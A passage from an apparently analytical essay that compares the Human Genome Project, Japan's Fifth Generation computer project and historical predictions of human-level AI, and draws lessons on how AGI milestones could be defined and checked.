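They soon moved the draft's deadline forward as well. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, when less than 15% of the genome had been sequenced, Collins proposed delivering the draft by the spring of 2000, 18 months early. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos recall in *The Human Genome Project* that this meant raising output about tenfold within months, although earlier attempts to raise it more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. The new sequencing machines worked badly at first. But by January 2000 the project's 20 centres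 were together reading 1,000 bases a second, day and night, though they had to read each stretch several times. President Clinton announced the draft on 26 June 2000. It still had about 150,000 gaps, and the centres spent almost three more years closing most of them.

### What the project delivered

The table combines the due dates in the successive plans with the results that NHGRI published in 2003.

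| Measure | Goal | Due | Result | Date of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 1995 | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 landmarks | 1995, later 1998 | 52,000 landmarks | October 1998 |
| Sequencing output | 500 million bases a year | 2003 | More than 1,400 million a year | November 2002 |
| Cost of a finished base | Under $0.25 | 2003 | Under $0.09 | November 2002 |
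| Single-base differences between people | 100,000 mapped | 2003 | 3.7 million mapped | February 2003 |
| Gene-containing part of the human sequence | 95%, at 99.99% accuracy | 2003 | 99%, at 99.99% accuracy | April 2003 |

At the output and cost of November 2002, laboratories could have sequenced 3 billion bases in about two years for less than $270 million.

NHGRI announced that the project had met or surpassed all its goals. This is true of the final goals, but NHGRI's list omits the goal of 600 trainees and the original date for the physical map. Each revision gave the planners a chance to drop a goal they were going to miss, as ITER's managers did with first plasma. There is still good reason to trust the genome planners' record, because they published every plan, so outsiders can check what changed, and their most important revision made the deadline earlier.

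The project cost less than planned because it ended sooner. The planned $3 billion over 15 years comes to $200 million a year, and the actual $2.7 billion over about 13 years comes to roughly the same. In 1995 The Spokesman-Review reported that the project had cost $871 million so far, against a projected $1 billion, but the 1993 figures suggest that part of the difference was money its leaders had wanted and not received. The $2.7 billion also covers only American spending. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, and several governments paid for the rest, which *Managing "Big Science"* (Lambright, 2002) puts at several hundred million dollars. The worldwide cost was therefore probably close to the original $3 billion.

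### Why it finished early

The project benefited from having a product that could be counted. The centres had to put new sequence into a public database within 24 hours, so anyone could see how much there was. Collins and colleagues report that NHGRI staff followed each centre's output through weekly reports. Centres also checked random samples of one another's work, and managers were ready to reassign a slow centre's share. NIH stopped funding centres that fell too far behind on output or cost. A missed milestone therefore had consequences within months, instead of coming to light in 2005.

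The basic method also worked from the start. In 1990 scientists could already sequence any ordinary piece of DNA, slowly and expensively, using a chemical technique Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s. The project finished with an improved version of the same technique. Robots prepared the samples, better enzymes and dyes gave clearer readings, and new machines needed less human attention. A new generation of technology reached NHGRI's centres only around the start of 2008. The cost of sequencing one genome fell from $7.1 million in October 2007 to about $155,000 in April 2009, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's figures. If the project had needed the new technology, it would probably have missed its 2005 deadline.

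The project paid for pilot work at a dozen centres to improve the technique, and put off most human sequencing until costs had come down, which is partly why it had so little finished sequence in 1998. Cost and speed were better guides to the completion date than the share of the genome already done. They were also milestones that managers could act on, because an expensive or slow step showed where to spend next. Unlike the fusion planners of 1976, the genome planners received most of the money they had asked for.

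The project also gained a rival in May 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years for $300 million. Celera planned to charge for some access to its data, so the public project's leaders had open access to defend as well as their prestige. Lambright lists competition as one of the five main causes of the project's success, along with a clear goal, a flexible organisation, political support and leadership.

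It is hard to say how much difference Celera made. *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) quotes Collins as admitting that private plans had a "crystallizing effect" on the new deadline, but insisting that the public project would have kept to it even if Celera had withdrawn. The timing partly supports Collins. Planning for the 1998 goals took a year and a half, so it began before Venter's announcement, and the heads of some large centres had been asking for a faster pace since the mid-1990s. The decision in Houston to produce the draft 18 months early is harder to explain without Celera. Competition probably brought the draft forward more than it did the finished sequence.

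### What "complete" meant

The finished sequence of 2003 covered about 99% of the part of the genome that contains genes, but only about 92% of the whole genome, according to yourgenome's *When was the Human Genome Project completed?* Most of the missing 8%, about 240 million bases, was highly repetitive DNA with few known genes. Much of it lay in the centromeres, the narrow regions where the two copies of a chromosome join before a cell divides. Scientists filled in the rest and published a complete sequence in 2022.

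One of the project's goals in 1990 was "determination of the complete sequence of human DNA". Two people who bet on whether that would happen by the end of 2005 could have disagreed about who won, because the goal was met either in 2003 or more than 16 years after the deadline, depending on what counts as "complete".

In 1998, several of the project's advisers worried that, without a more detailed definition of a complete genome, the project's leaders could simply declare it complete when 2003 arrived. The final plan allowed at most one error in 10,000 bases and required laboratories to record the size and position of any gap they could not close. It also stated that "finished" covered only DNA that scientists could reliably copy and sequence with current technology, and that the centromeres might not be done by 2003.

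That last condition was a weakness, because it allowed a region to be excluded just for being difficult. In 2003, NHGRI also gave the goal as 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome, a figure absent from its 1998 announcement. But the leaders had published the main exclusions five years before they claimed success, and they said in 2003 that fewer than 400 gaps remained, so outsiders could work out what the project had achieved even if they disagreed with calling it complete. An AGI roadmap could likewise list in advance which abilities are excluded, such as physical work, and which test a system has to pass. It would do better to avoid a definition that depends on what current methods can achieve.

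### What an AGI project shares with this one

AGI developers have plenty of money, face competition, and invest heavily in the technology itself. They can also set milestones for cost and throughput. For example, a company could aim for a system that completes 90% of a fixed set of month-long software jobs for under $100 each, with outside engineers grading the work. It could then report the success rate and cost every quarter, as NHGRI did with DNA bases.

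However, a falling cost for software jobs would not show how much work remained before AGI. When geneticists had sequenced 6% of the genome, they knew that 94% was left and that most of it would be the same kind of work. Nobody knows the total amount of work that AGI requires. The genome planners could also estimate in 1990 what the whole job would cost with existing methods, so their main uncertainty was how far the price would fall. AGI developers could do the same only if current methods are enough, and even then they would be guessing how much computing power they needed.

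Outsiders also have less to check, because AI companies often keep their strongest systems private for months, whereas genome centres released their results within a day. Competition could make the problem of definition worse, since a company that wants to be first to AGI has a reason to choose an easy definition. Some of the genome project's advisers feared that people would accept the rough draft as the final version, but the project had an agreed accuracy standard, which the centres later met. AGI has no agreed standard by which others could judge a company's result incomplete.

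## Japan's Fifth Generation computers: a ten-year plan for intelligent machines

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the ten-year Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Its planners meant to build fast computers of a new kind, which they expected would make intelligent machines possible. The project had no measure of progress as direct as that of genome sequencing, where every finished DNA base was a piece of the final product. The engineers reached their main speed target, but the machines that were supposed to converse, translate and learn did not appear.

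### What the planners promised

MITI had asked JIPDEC, a non-profit computing organisation that it supported, to work out what computers the 1990s would need. A committee began work in 1979, and its members met more than a hundred times before presenting their ideas at a Tokyo conference in October 1981. In its summary of the plan, JIPDEC (1982) expected fifth-generation computers to be in wide use in the 1990s, with intelligence that would "approach that of a human being". People would speak to them in everyday language or show them pictures. The computers would learn, interpret vague requests, and write their own programs from a description of what the user wanted. Applications would include translation, question answering and robots. JIPDEC also hoped the computers would raise productivity in farming and public services and help with the costs of an ageing population.

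The announcement alarmed computer scientists and governments abroad. In 1984 the computer scientist Brian Gaines pointed out in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* that researchers had oversold AI in the 1960s and suffered a backlash in the 1970s. He asked whether the same thing was happening again.

The narrower engineering goal was to finish with a prototype of about 1,000 processors, running at between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. These figures come from a 1993 overview in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* by Koichi Furukawa, a former deputy research director of the project. Gaines had already reported the upper figure in 1984, so it was not invented afterwards to suit the results.

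### Logic programming and inference machines

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. The facts might be that Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Carl's parent. A rule might state that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To find Carl's grandparent, the computer looks for values of X and Y that satisfy both conditions. If one choice fails, it goes back and tries another. Each application of a rule is roughly one logical inference. At first the project used Prolog, the best-known logic programming language.

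An inference machine is a computer designed to carry out these steps quickly. A parallel inference machine divides them among many processors that work at the same time. The speed-up is rarely proportional to the number of processors, because they have to exchange results and sometimes wait for one another.

The plan depended on three assumptions: that logic programming was the right basis for AI, that hardware built for it would outperform general-purpose computers, and that people could write down the knowledge an intelligent machine needs. The plan called for machines that could learn, but its design relied on "knowledge bases", large stores of facts and rules that human designers would build with the computer's help.

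### Three stages, eleven years

MITI and a group of companies set up a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), with Kazuhiro Fuchi as head of research. It began with about 40 researchers and grew to about 200, according to Michard, who reviewed the project's closing conference. Most of the researchers came from computer manufacturers, stayed for three years and then returned. MITI paid for the research but had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance.

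| Stage (fiscal years) | Budget | Planned result | What ICOT built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, 1982–84 | ¥8.3 billion | Basic technology | A single-processor inference machine, about 35,000 inferences per second |
| Intermediate, 1985–88 | ¥21.6 billion | Small and medium-sized subsystems | An improved version, 330,000 inferences per second, and a parallel machine with 64 processors |
| Final, 1989–92 | ¥24.3 billion | A complete prototype | Five parallel designs, the fastest measured at about 150 million inferences per second |

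The total was about ¥54 billion, which Ishikawa (1993) converted to $417 million in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. The final stage was meant to last three years, but MITI added a fourth for evaluation and improvements.

ICOT left some details of the plan open in 1982. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, the managers planned each stage at the end of the one before, and the budget was to depend on what the researchers had achieved. The first stage gave them good reason to continue. Gaines reported a target of 30,000 inferences per second for the first machine. ICOT beat that target and made about 100 copies of the machine for its researchers.

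The researchers then found that Prolog had no good way of describing tasks that run at the same time. One of them, Kazunori Ueda, designed a new logic language in which a rule can wait for the information it needs. JIPDEC gives the example of a ticket machine that takes a passenger's money, waits for the passenger to press a button, and then issues the matching ticket. ICOT built its main language, KL1, around this idea. But a KL1 program that has chosen a rule cannot go back and try another, so programmers had to find ways to reproduce the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive.

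Once KL1 was settled, one group could design parallel hardware while another wrote software for it. In March 1992, shortly before the project's closing conference, a machine with 256 processors had just begun running a few test programs. ICOT expected a peak speed of more than 100 million inferences per second, though much less on practical programs. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, report a measured speed of 150 million, near the bottom of the planned range. No single machine reached the original goal of 1,000 processors. The largest design had 512, and only the three largest combined had more than 1,000.

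It was still a large advance. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, David Warren, a computer scientist at Bristol University, said the best Prolog systems managed about 40,000 inferences per second when the project began. He put the gain at more than a thousandfold, though he noted that an inference in KL1 does slightly less work than one in Prolog.

### From AI to parallel computing

By 1989 the project's leaders were describing its purpose differently. When they showed a 16-processor machine in the United States, they acknowledged that they had not made the AI advances they had originally anticipated, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* reported. Fuchi told the newspaper that the main goal was now parallel processing and the programming for it, rather than understanding language. By that standard, he considered progress "very satisfactory".

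The change was partly in emphasis. Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, had already presented the project as a source of basic technology for future systems, with machine translation as one example. Wolfgang Bibel, a German logician, had known the project's leaders since 1979. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), he wrote that the planners had included a broad vision of intelligent machines for political reasons, and that the public had from the start mistaken it for the final target.

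That excuse is only partly convincing. The prototype was always the project's main engineering goal, and researchers who followed the work closely probably knew it. But in its summary, JIPDEC presented translation and speech understanding as basic applications of the new computers, and expected people to be using those computers within about ten years. A newspaper reader in 1982 could reasonably have concluded that Japan was promising talking computers.

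### What became of the three assumptions

ICOT showed that logic programming could do more than many people had thought. Its researchers wrote an entire operating system, the software that runs a computer's basic functions, in KL1. Bibel counted about 133,000 lines of code and concluded that logic made programmers more productive "by orders of magnitude". But this was an impression from watching demonstrations, and nobody had given the same job to a team using conventional methods. Ehud Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist whose own language had influenced KL1, concluded more cautiously that ICOT's applications showed that logic programming was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives.

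By then it was also unclear how much of the original idea ICOT had tested. Warren considered KL1 too low-level for most users and questioned whether it was still logic programming in the original sense. Programmers had to specify which tasks would run in parallel, but Warren would have preferred a system that worked this out automatically.

Choosing logic was reasonable in 1982. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argued that the planners had no alternative, because neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections) were still "a good seven years away". He also noticed that the plan for MITI's next computing programme read almost like the old one with "logic" replaced by "neural networks". Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Logic is still used in AI, for instance in programs that check mathematical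 proofs, but it did not become the foundation the planners expected.

The assumption about hardware fared worse, at least for these machines. Warren reported in 1992 that the latest general-purpose processors already at least matched ICOT's single-processor machines, and he thought commercial parallel computers might come close to its largest ones. One of ICOT's own tests supported this. A program that planned the wiring on a chip ran 16 times faster on 64 processors than on one, about as fast as it ran on a high-end general-purpose computer. ICOT's researchers expected their largest new machine to run it 20 times faster.

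Special hardware had to compete with ordinary computers that kept improving. The American analyst David Kahaner published extracts from Furukawa's overview, including an estimate that chip capacity quadrupled every three years. If ordinary computers gained speed at that rate, a special machine that took three years to build would need a design four times as fast just to match them when it was finished. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, also reports that MITI's two-year follow-on project was to adapt KL1 to ordinary computers running Unix, a widely used operating system. Bibel still believed that special machines would win eventually. In a sense they have, since AI companies now use special chips, but these are designed for neural networks rather than logic.

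The project did much less to test whether people could write down the knowledge an intelligent machine needs. Companies were trying out expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. JIPDEC's research director, Yuji Yamadori, recalled a warning that AI would not spread much further because nobody had established reliable methods for developing such systems. ICOT and JIPDEC opened a joint centre in 1986 to study the problem. But the language ICOT's researchers meant to use for writing down knowledge was still not quite ready in the project's tenth year. Warren thought ICOT had spent too much effort on hardware and operating systems, and too little on knowledge processing, which was supposed to be the project's main purpose. Language models have since acquired most of their knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, without anyone writing it out as rules.

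### The verdicts of June 1992

On 3 June 1992, ICOT held a closed workshop in Tokyo at which ten foreign researchers each had ten minutes to evaluate the project. They were not entirely outsiders. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the overseas guests as scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the work, and Fuchi chaired the workshop. Bibel admitted he might be biased, and Shapiro joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had waged psychological warfare on the two MITI officials present by praising the project one after another and urging them to keep ICOT open.

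Their criticisms are therefore more informative than their praise. Bibel called the project an outstanding success and thought that ICOT had met all its core milestones, although it had dropped some less central topics. But he also put the project's economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". Hervé Gallaire, who had run a similar European laboratory, wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that the scientific success was beyond dispute and that he had never believed in the grander aims. But he had expected somebody to be using the technology by 1992, and found little sign of it in real applications, at the computer manufacturers or in the rest of AI.

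The press was harsher. Two days after the workshop, The New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its goals and failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. MITI was offering the software free to anyone who wanted it. Watkins reprints the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. In it, Fuchi said that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and now complained that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

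Both verdicts are accurate about the goals they consider. ICOT's machines met the speed target in the prototype's specification, though with fewer processors than specified, but the project kept almost none of the promises made in 1981. It also trained hundreds of engineers and prompted rival programmes in America and Europe, which several evaluators counted as major achievements. These are real benefits, but nobody would have spent ¥54 billion to increase American funding for computer science.

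The manufacturers' opinion is harder to dismiss than the newspapers', because they had lent staff to the project and knew the technology well. Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that the manufacturers became disenchanted because the applications never got beyond demonstrations and the programming language was outside the mainstream. Edward Feigenbaum had predicted in a 1983 book that the project would largely succeed, so he was not predisposed to criticize it.

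### Milestones that left the main assumption untested

ICOT had dates, measurable targets and a review after each stage. But it mainly measured inference speed, which could rise a thousandfold without showing whether faster inference made a machine any better at understanding a sentence.

Some invented numbers show how little such milestones can reveal. Suppose that each of three stages has an independent 90% chance of delivering its components, and that there is a 20% chance that the finished components will lead to intelligent machines. The chance of reaching the goal is

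0.9³ × 0.2 ≈ 0.15,

or about 15%. If every component arrives on time, the chance rises only to 20%, and by then the project has spent its ten years and its budget.

Now suppose that in the third year the team runs a small contest between a logic program and the best conventional program, on a task such as answering questions about a short text. The logic program has an 80% chance of winning if the central assumption is true and a 30% chance if it is false. A win would raise the team's confidence in the assumption from 20% to 40%. A loss would cut it to about 7%, and the team would still have seven years to try something else.

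Warren recommended comparisons of this kind in 1992, arguing that ICOT needed to show that its applications performed better than conventional ones that took similar effort to write. Shapiro wanted the people who needed an application to develop it, rather than a team inside ICOT. Bibel thought it shortsighted to complain that ICOT had tested its approach so late, because nobody could demonstrate it before the machines and basic software existed. That is true of the largest parallel programs, but ICOT had working single-processor machines from the first stage, and its researchers had written a language-understanding system called DUALS. They could have compared DUALS with conventional programs and checked whether faster machines improved its answers as well as its speed.

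Warren also blamed the project's fixed phases and milestones, which in his view suited industrial development better than basic research. ICOT did replace its main language halfway through and plan each stage in the light of the last, but it changed only how it pursued logic programming, and none of its reviews led it to reconsider logic itself. Bibel and Gallaire admired this persistence, with some reason, since a laboratory that changes direction after every disappointment will seldom finish anything difficult. *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, another of the 1992 evaluations, recommends a stable research programme whose managers still expect its direction to change and can distinguish "between negative results and incompetence". That distinction matters because a team that fears being called incompetent has little reason to set a test that its central idea might fail.

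A company that plans to reach AGI by building ever larger data centers could make the same mistake if it counted only the chips it had installed. AI companies are better placed than ICOT was, because they can test whether more computing power has made each new model more capable. The results are some evidence of whether more computing power is bringing AGI closer, but only for the abilities the tests cover. If AGI also needs an ability that nobody has thought to test, a company could open every data center on time, see its scores rise each year, and still be wrong about when it will reach AGI.

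## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to 2012

When JIPDEC announced in 1982 that computers would soon approach human intelligence, AI researchers had been predicting much the same thing for 25 years. People still quote the early predictions as proof that AI always takes longer than its researchers expect, though several of the quotations have changed as people repeated them. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy Project, looked up many of the originals and found that some are as bold as people say, others are milder in context, and the most extreme one may be made up.

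### What the pioneers predicted

The field got its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people work for two months on problems such as using language and forming abstractions, and thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems". This was a more modest aim than creating a thinking machine in one summer, which people sometimes say they planned. They also conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but gave no date. Nobody can judge whether they were right about the summer's progress, because the proposal does not define a significant advance. John McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

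*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the text of a speech that Herbert Simon delivered to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. In it, Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. They predicted that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics admired, and that computer programs would become central to most theories in psychology. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the speech.

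IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the first prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten. The second also came true decades late, though the exact year depends on which theorems count as important. The third had no clear test. Simon said in the same speech that a computer in Illinois was already composing music and that a "competent judge" found the music aesthetically interesting, so a lenient critic could have counted the prediction as fulfilled almost immediately.

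These predictions were about particular tasks or fields. Simon and Newell's prediction about general intelligence was much vaguer. They expected machines to handle, "in a visible future", a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Simon warned the audience that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few". The mathematician Richard Bellman nevertheless found the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, according to Simon and Newell's reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958). A chess player quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembers laughing at the speech "because I knew too much about chess", but misdates it to 1956.

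Many early researchers cared about chess because they thought it would reveal how intelligence works in general. According to a 1983 history quoted by Muehlhauser, they expected that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. But Deep Blue could only play chess. The chess milestone had an excellent test, but researchers were wrong to assume that reaching it would reveal how intelligence works in general. ICOT's inference speed had a similar weakness as a milestone.

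Simon's most famous prediction is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage companies, though writers often date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. American Heritage (2001) places it around 1967 and gives the deadline as 1985. In the essay's next sentence, Simon adds that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore thinks it is unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) argues that the essay's predictions have held up remarkably well.

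The context only partly excuses Simon's prediction. Comparative advantage depends on who is relatively better at a job, so a manager who types faster than the secretary may still leave the typing to the secretary. Similarly, machines could be able to do every job while people kept the ones in which the machines' lead was smallest. Taken literally, his prediction was right that people would still have jobs but wrong that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980.

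Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 then and died in 2016, before any machine had done so. In 1967 he wrote more confidently that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". American Heritage omits the middle of this sentence without marking the cut. It also quotes Minsky as adding that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", which may be a misquotation of a line from a 1970 magazine article, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

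The most extreme quotation comes from the same article, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine feature that quotes Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and describes a robot touring the corridors of a laboratory. One of the robot's builders said that they never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computers at the time. Darrach also reports that many of Minsky's colleagues estimated 15 years instead, but this depends on the same reporter. Counts of failed predictions should probably exclude the Minsky quotation.

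I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, was unusual in giving ranges. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one within a century. That put it between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, and by 1970 he was expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. No such machine existed by 2004, the end of that range.

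### Researchers who expected a longer wait

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961, he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single component had an easily described job. This is a fair description of a neural network. Shannon gave no date for machines smarter than people, so his opinion would not appear in a list of dated predictions.

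Outsiders could be sceptical too. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said that an existing IBM computer with more memory might be able to match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. He was more willing to bet that it could learn to read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

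The earliest known survey, from 1972, shows that the famous optimists were not typical. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. The first two groups had been proved wrong by 1992 and 2022 respectively, but the third may still be right.

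Optimism faded soon afterwards. A 1977 article quoted McCarthy as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", in that order, and would take five to 500 years. In one collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. He concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems rather than human-level AI. If he is right, JIPDEC's promises were unusual in the field.

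### Armstrong and Sotala's dataset

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in the predictions as a group. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median estimate of a group of experts. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), he used it unchanged. These rules made the predictions comparable but removed useful information. For example, Good's 1970 forecast of 1994, give or take ten years, would become 1994.

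The predicted dates commonly differed by 50 years. But 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put AI 16 to 25 years away, which gave some support to the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. There was less support for the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

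Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor predictions before they looked at any dates. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they do the same task repeatedly, soon learn whether they were right, and can break the problem into parts. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 1970 that AGI would arrive in 2000 had to wait 30 years to find out. Forecasters could have divided the problem into parts and dated some intermediate steps, but they had no agreed way to do so, and surprisingly many relied on their feelings. Armstrong and Sotala thought only one of the conditions that help experts clearly applied to AI, namely that people expect some errors.

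Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning hard work and money, from insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take, especially when the project is not their own. Insights, such as those needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, are much harder to predict. Many forecasters assumed that human-level AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, which treats the whole problem as grind. They seldom showed that no insight was missing. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up paper, concluded from five case studies that models do better than expert judgement and that experts are generally overconfident.

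### The mistaken column

The most striking result of the 2012 study was that experts seemed to predict no differently from anyone else. Of the 62 predictions attributed to experts, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the 33 others (39%). Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that this comparison was a mistake. She noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert, but it did have one for the method behind each prediction, where exactly 62 entries were labeled "expert authority".

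That label seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave detailed reasons could therefore be classed as a non-expert, while Darrach, the Life journalist, counted as an expert. At least five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because the data included more than one prediction from each of them. Such entries made up a little over 10% of the data. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

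Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what the predictors did.

| Predictors | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The difference doesn't show that AI researchers predict better than other people, because both the original comparison and the new one concern how far away the predicted dates were, and most of those dates had not yet arrived. AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because they knew more, or they may have chosen to work on AGI because they already thought it was close.

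The correction doesn't affect the disagreement between predictors, which never depended on the faulty column. When dates are 50 years apart, most of them must be badly wrong. The cluster of dates around 20 years ahead is weaker after the correction and appears mainly among AGI researchers and futurists. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes the evidence for the cluster as weak and finds little sign that a bias causes it. It adds that the predictions may be informative as a group even if most of them are far off.

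Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions looked much like 15 earlier ones that had already failed. The correction does not affect this argument, but the similarity was never strong evidence. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so a 1965 prediction that AI would arrive in 2050 could not be among the 15. The failed predictions were therefore bound to be fairly short-range, however good the reasoning behind them was.

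The data also came from a narrow range of sources. In an edited version with 65 forecasts by individuals, Muehlhauser found that 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts had links to the same futurists, and they might have found a different pattern if they had searched among machine learning researchers instead.

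### Why published dates tend to be early

People who think human-level AI is close have more reason to work on it, so AI experts are partly selected for optimism. AI Impacts guesses that this makes the median prediction in the most optimistic groups around two decades earlier. People who expect human-level AI soon also have more reason to announce their predictions, and editors have more reason to print them. AI Impacts expects this effect to be smaller, making voluntary public predictions less than a decade earlier than survey answers. Both figures are rough judgements.

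The 1972 survey can illustrate the second effect. Suppose half of the 27% who expected human-level AI within 20 years published their dates, but only a tenth of the other 73% did. For every 100 researchers, there would be 13.5 published dates within 20 years and 7.3 later ones. About 65% of the published dates would be within 20 years, even though only 27% of researchers expected human-level AI that soon. This can happen without any individual being biased, whereas the planning fallacy is a mistake in people's own estimates.

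Failed promises may also do less harm to a field with a vague goal. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that a technology with broad or unclear uses can recover from disappointment if its promoters change what they promise, which is much harder for a narrowly defined product such as insulin. A researcher who announces an early date for AI may therefore gain attention and lose little if the prediction fails.

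### Dates that have passed or are close

Some later predictions were also too early. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* forecast that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with abilities similar in many ways to a lizard's, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. By 2010 small robot vacuum cleaners existed, but nothing like the machines it described was in ordinary use.

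Predictions about computer chess became more accurate as the programs improved. According to the NZ Herald, Kurzweil said in 1990 that a computer would be able to beat a chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Kurzweil could look at several decades of progress in chess programs, whereas Simon and Newell had only a few rudimentary programs to go on in 1957.

Other predicted dates have not yet passed. Kurzweil has consistently predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superintelligence would probably arrive in the first third of this century. He relied partly on the growth of computing power, which left open whether new ideas were needed. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the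 people Kruel interviewed, gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

A single outcome cannot settle whether Legg's 50% was right, but the estimate looks far more reasonable now than most people would have thought in 2011, when AI could do very little of what it does today. Legg was predicting 17 years ahead, within the cluster that Armstrong and Sotala treated as a warning sign. Good's 1962 prediction was for 16 years ahead and failed completely. Anyone who rejected it because "AI is always 20 years away" would have been right, but that was not a good reason to dismiss Legg's estimate.

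## Self-driving cars: promised dates and actual service

Most of the dates companies gave for self-driving cars have passed, so they are easier to judge than forecasts of human-level AI. Nearly all were too early, but people in 14 American cities can now hire a driverless car.

### Three public tests

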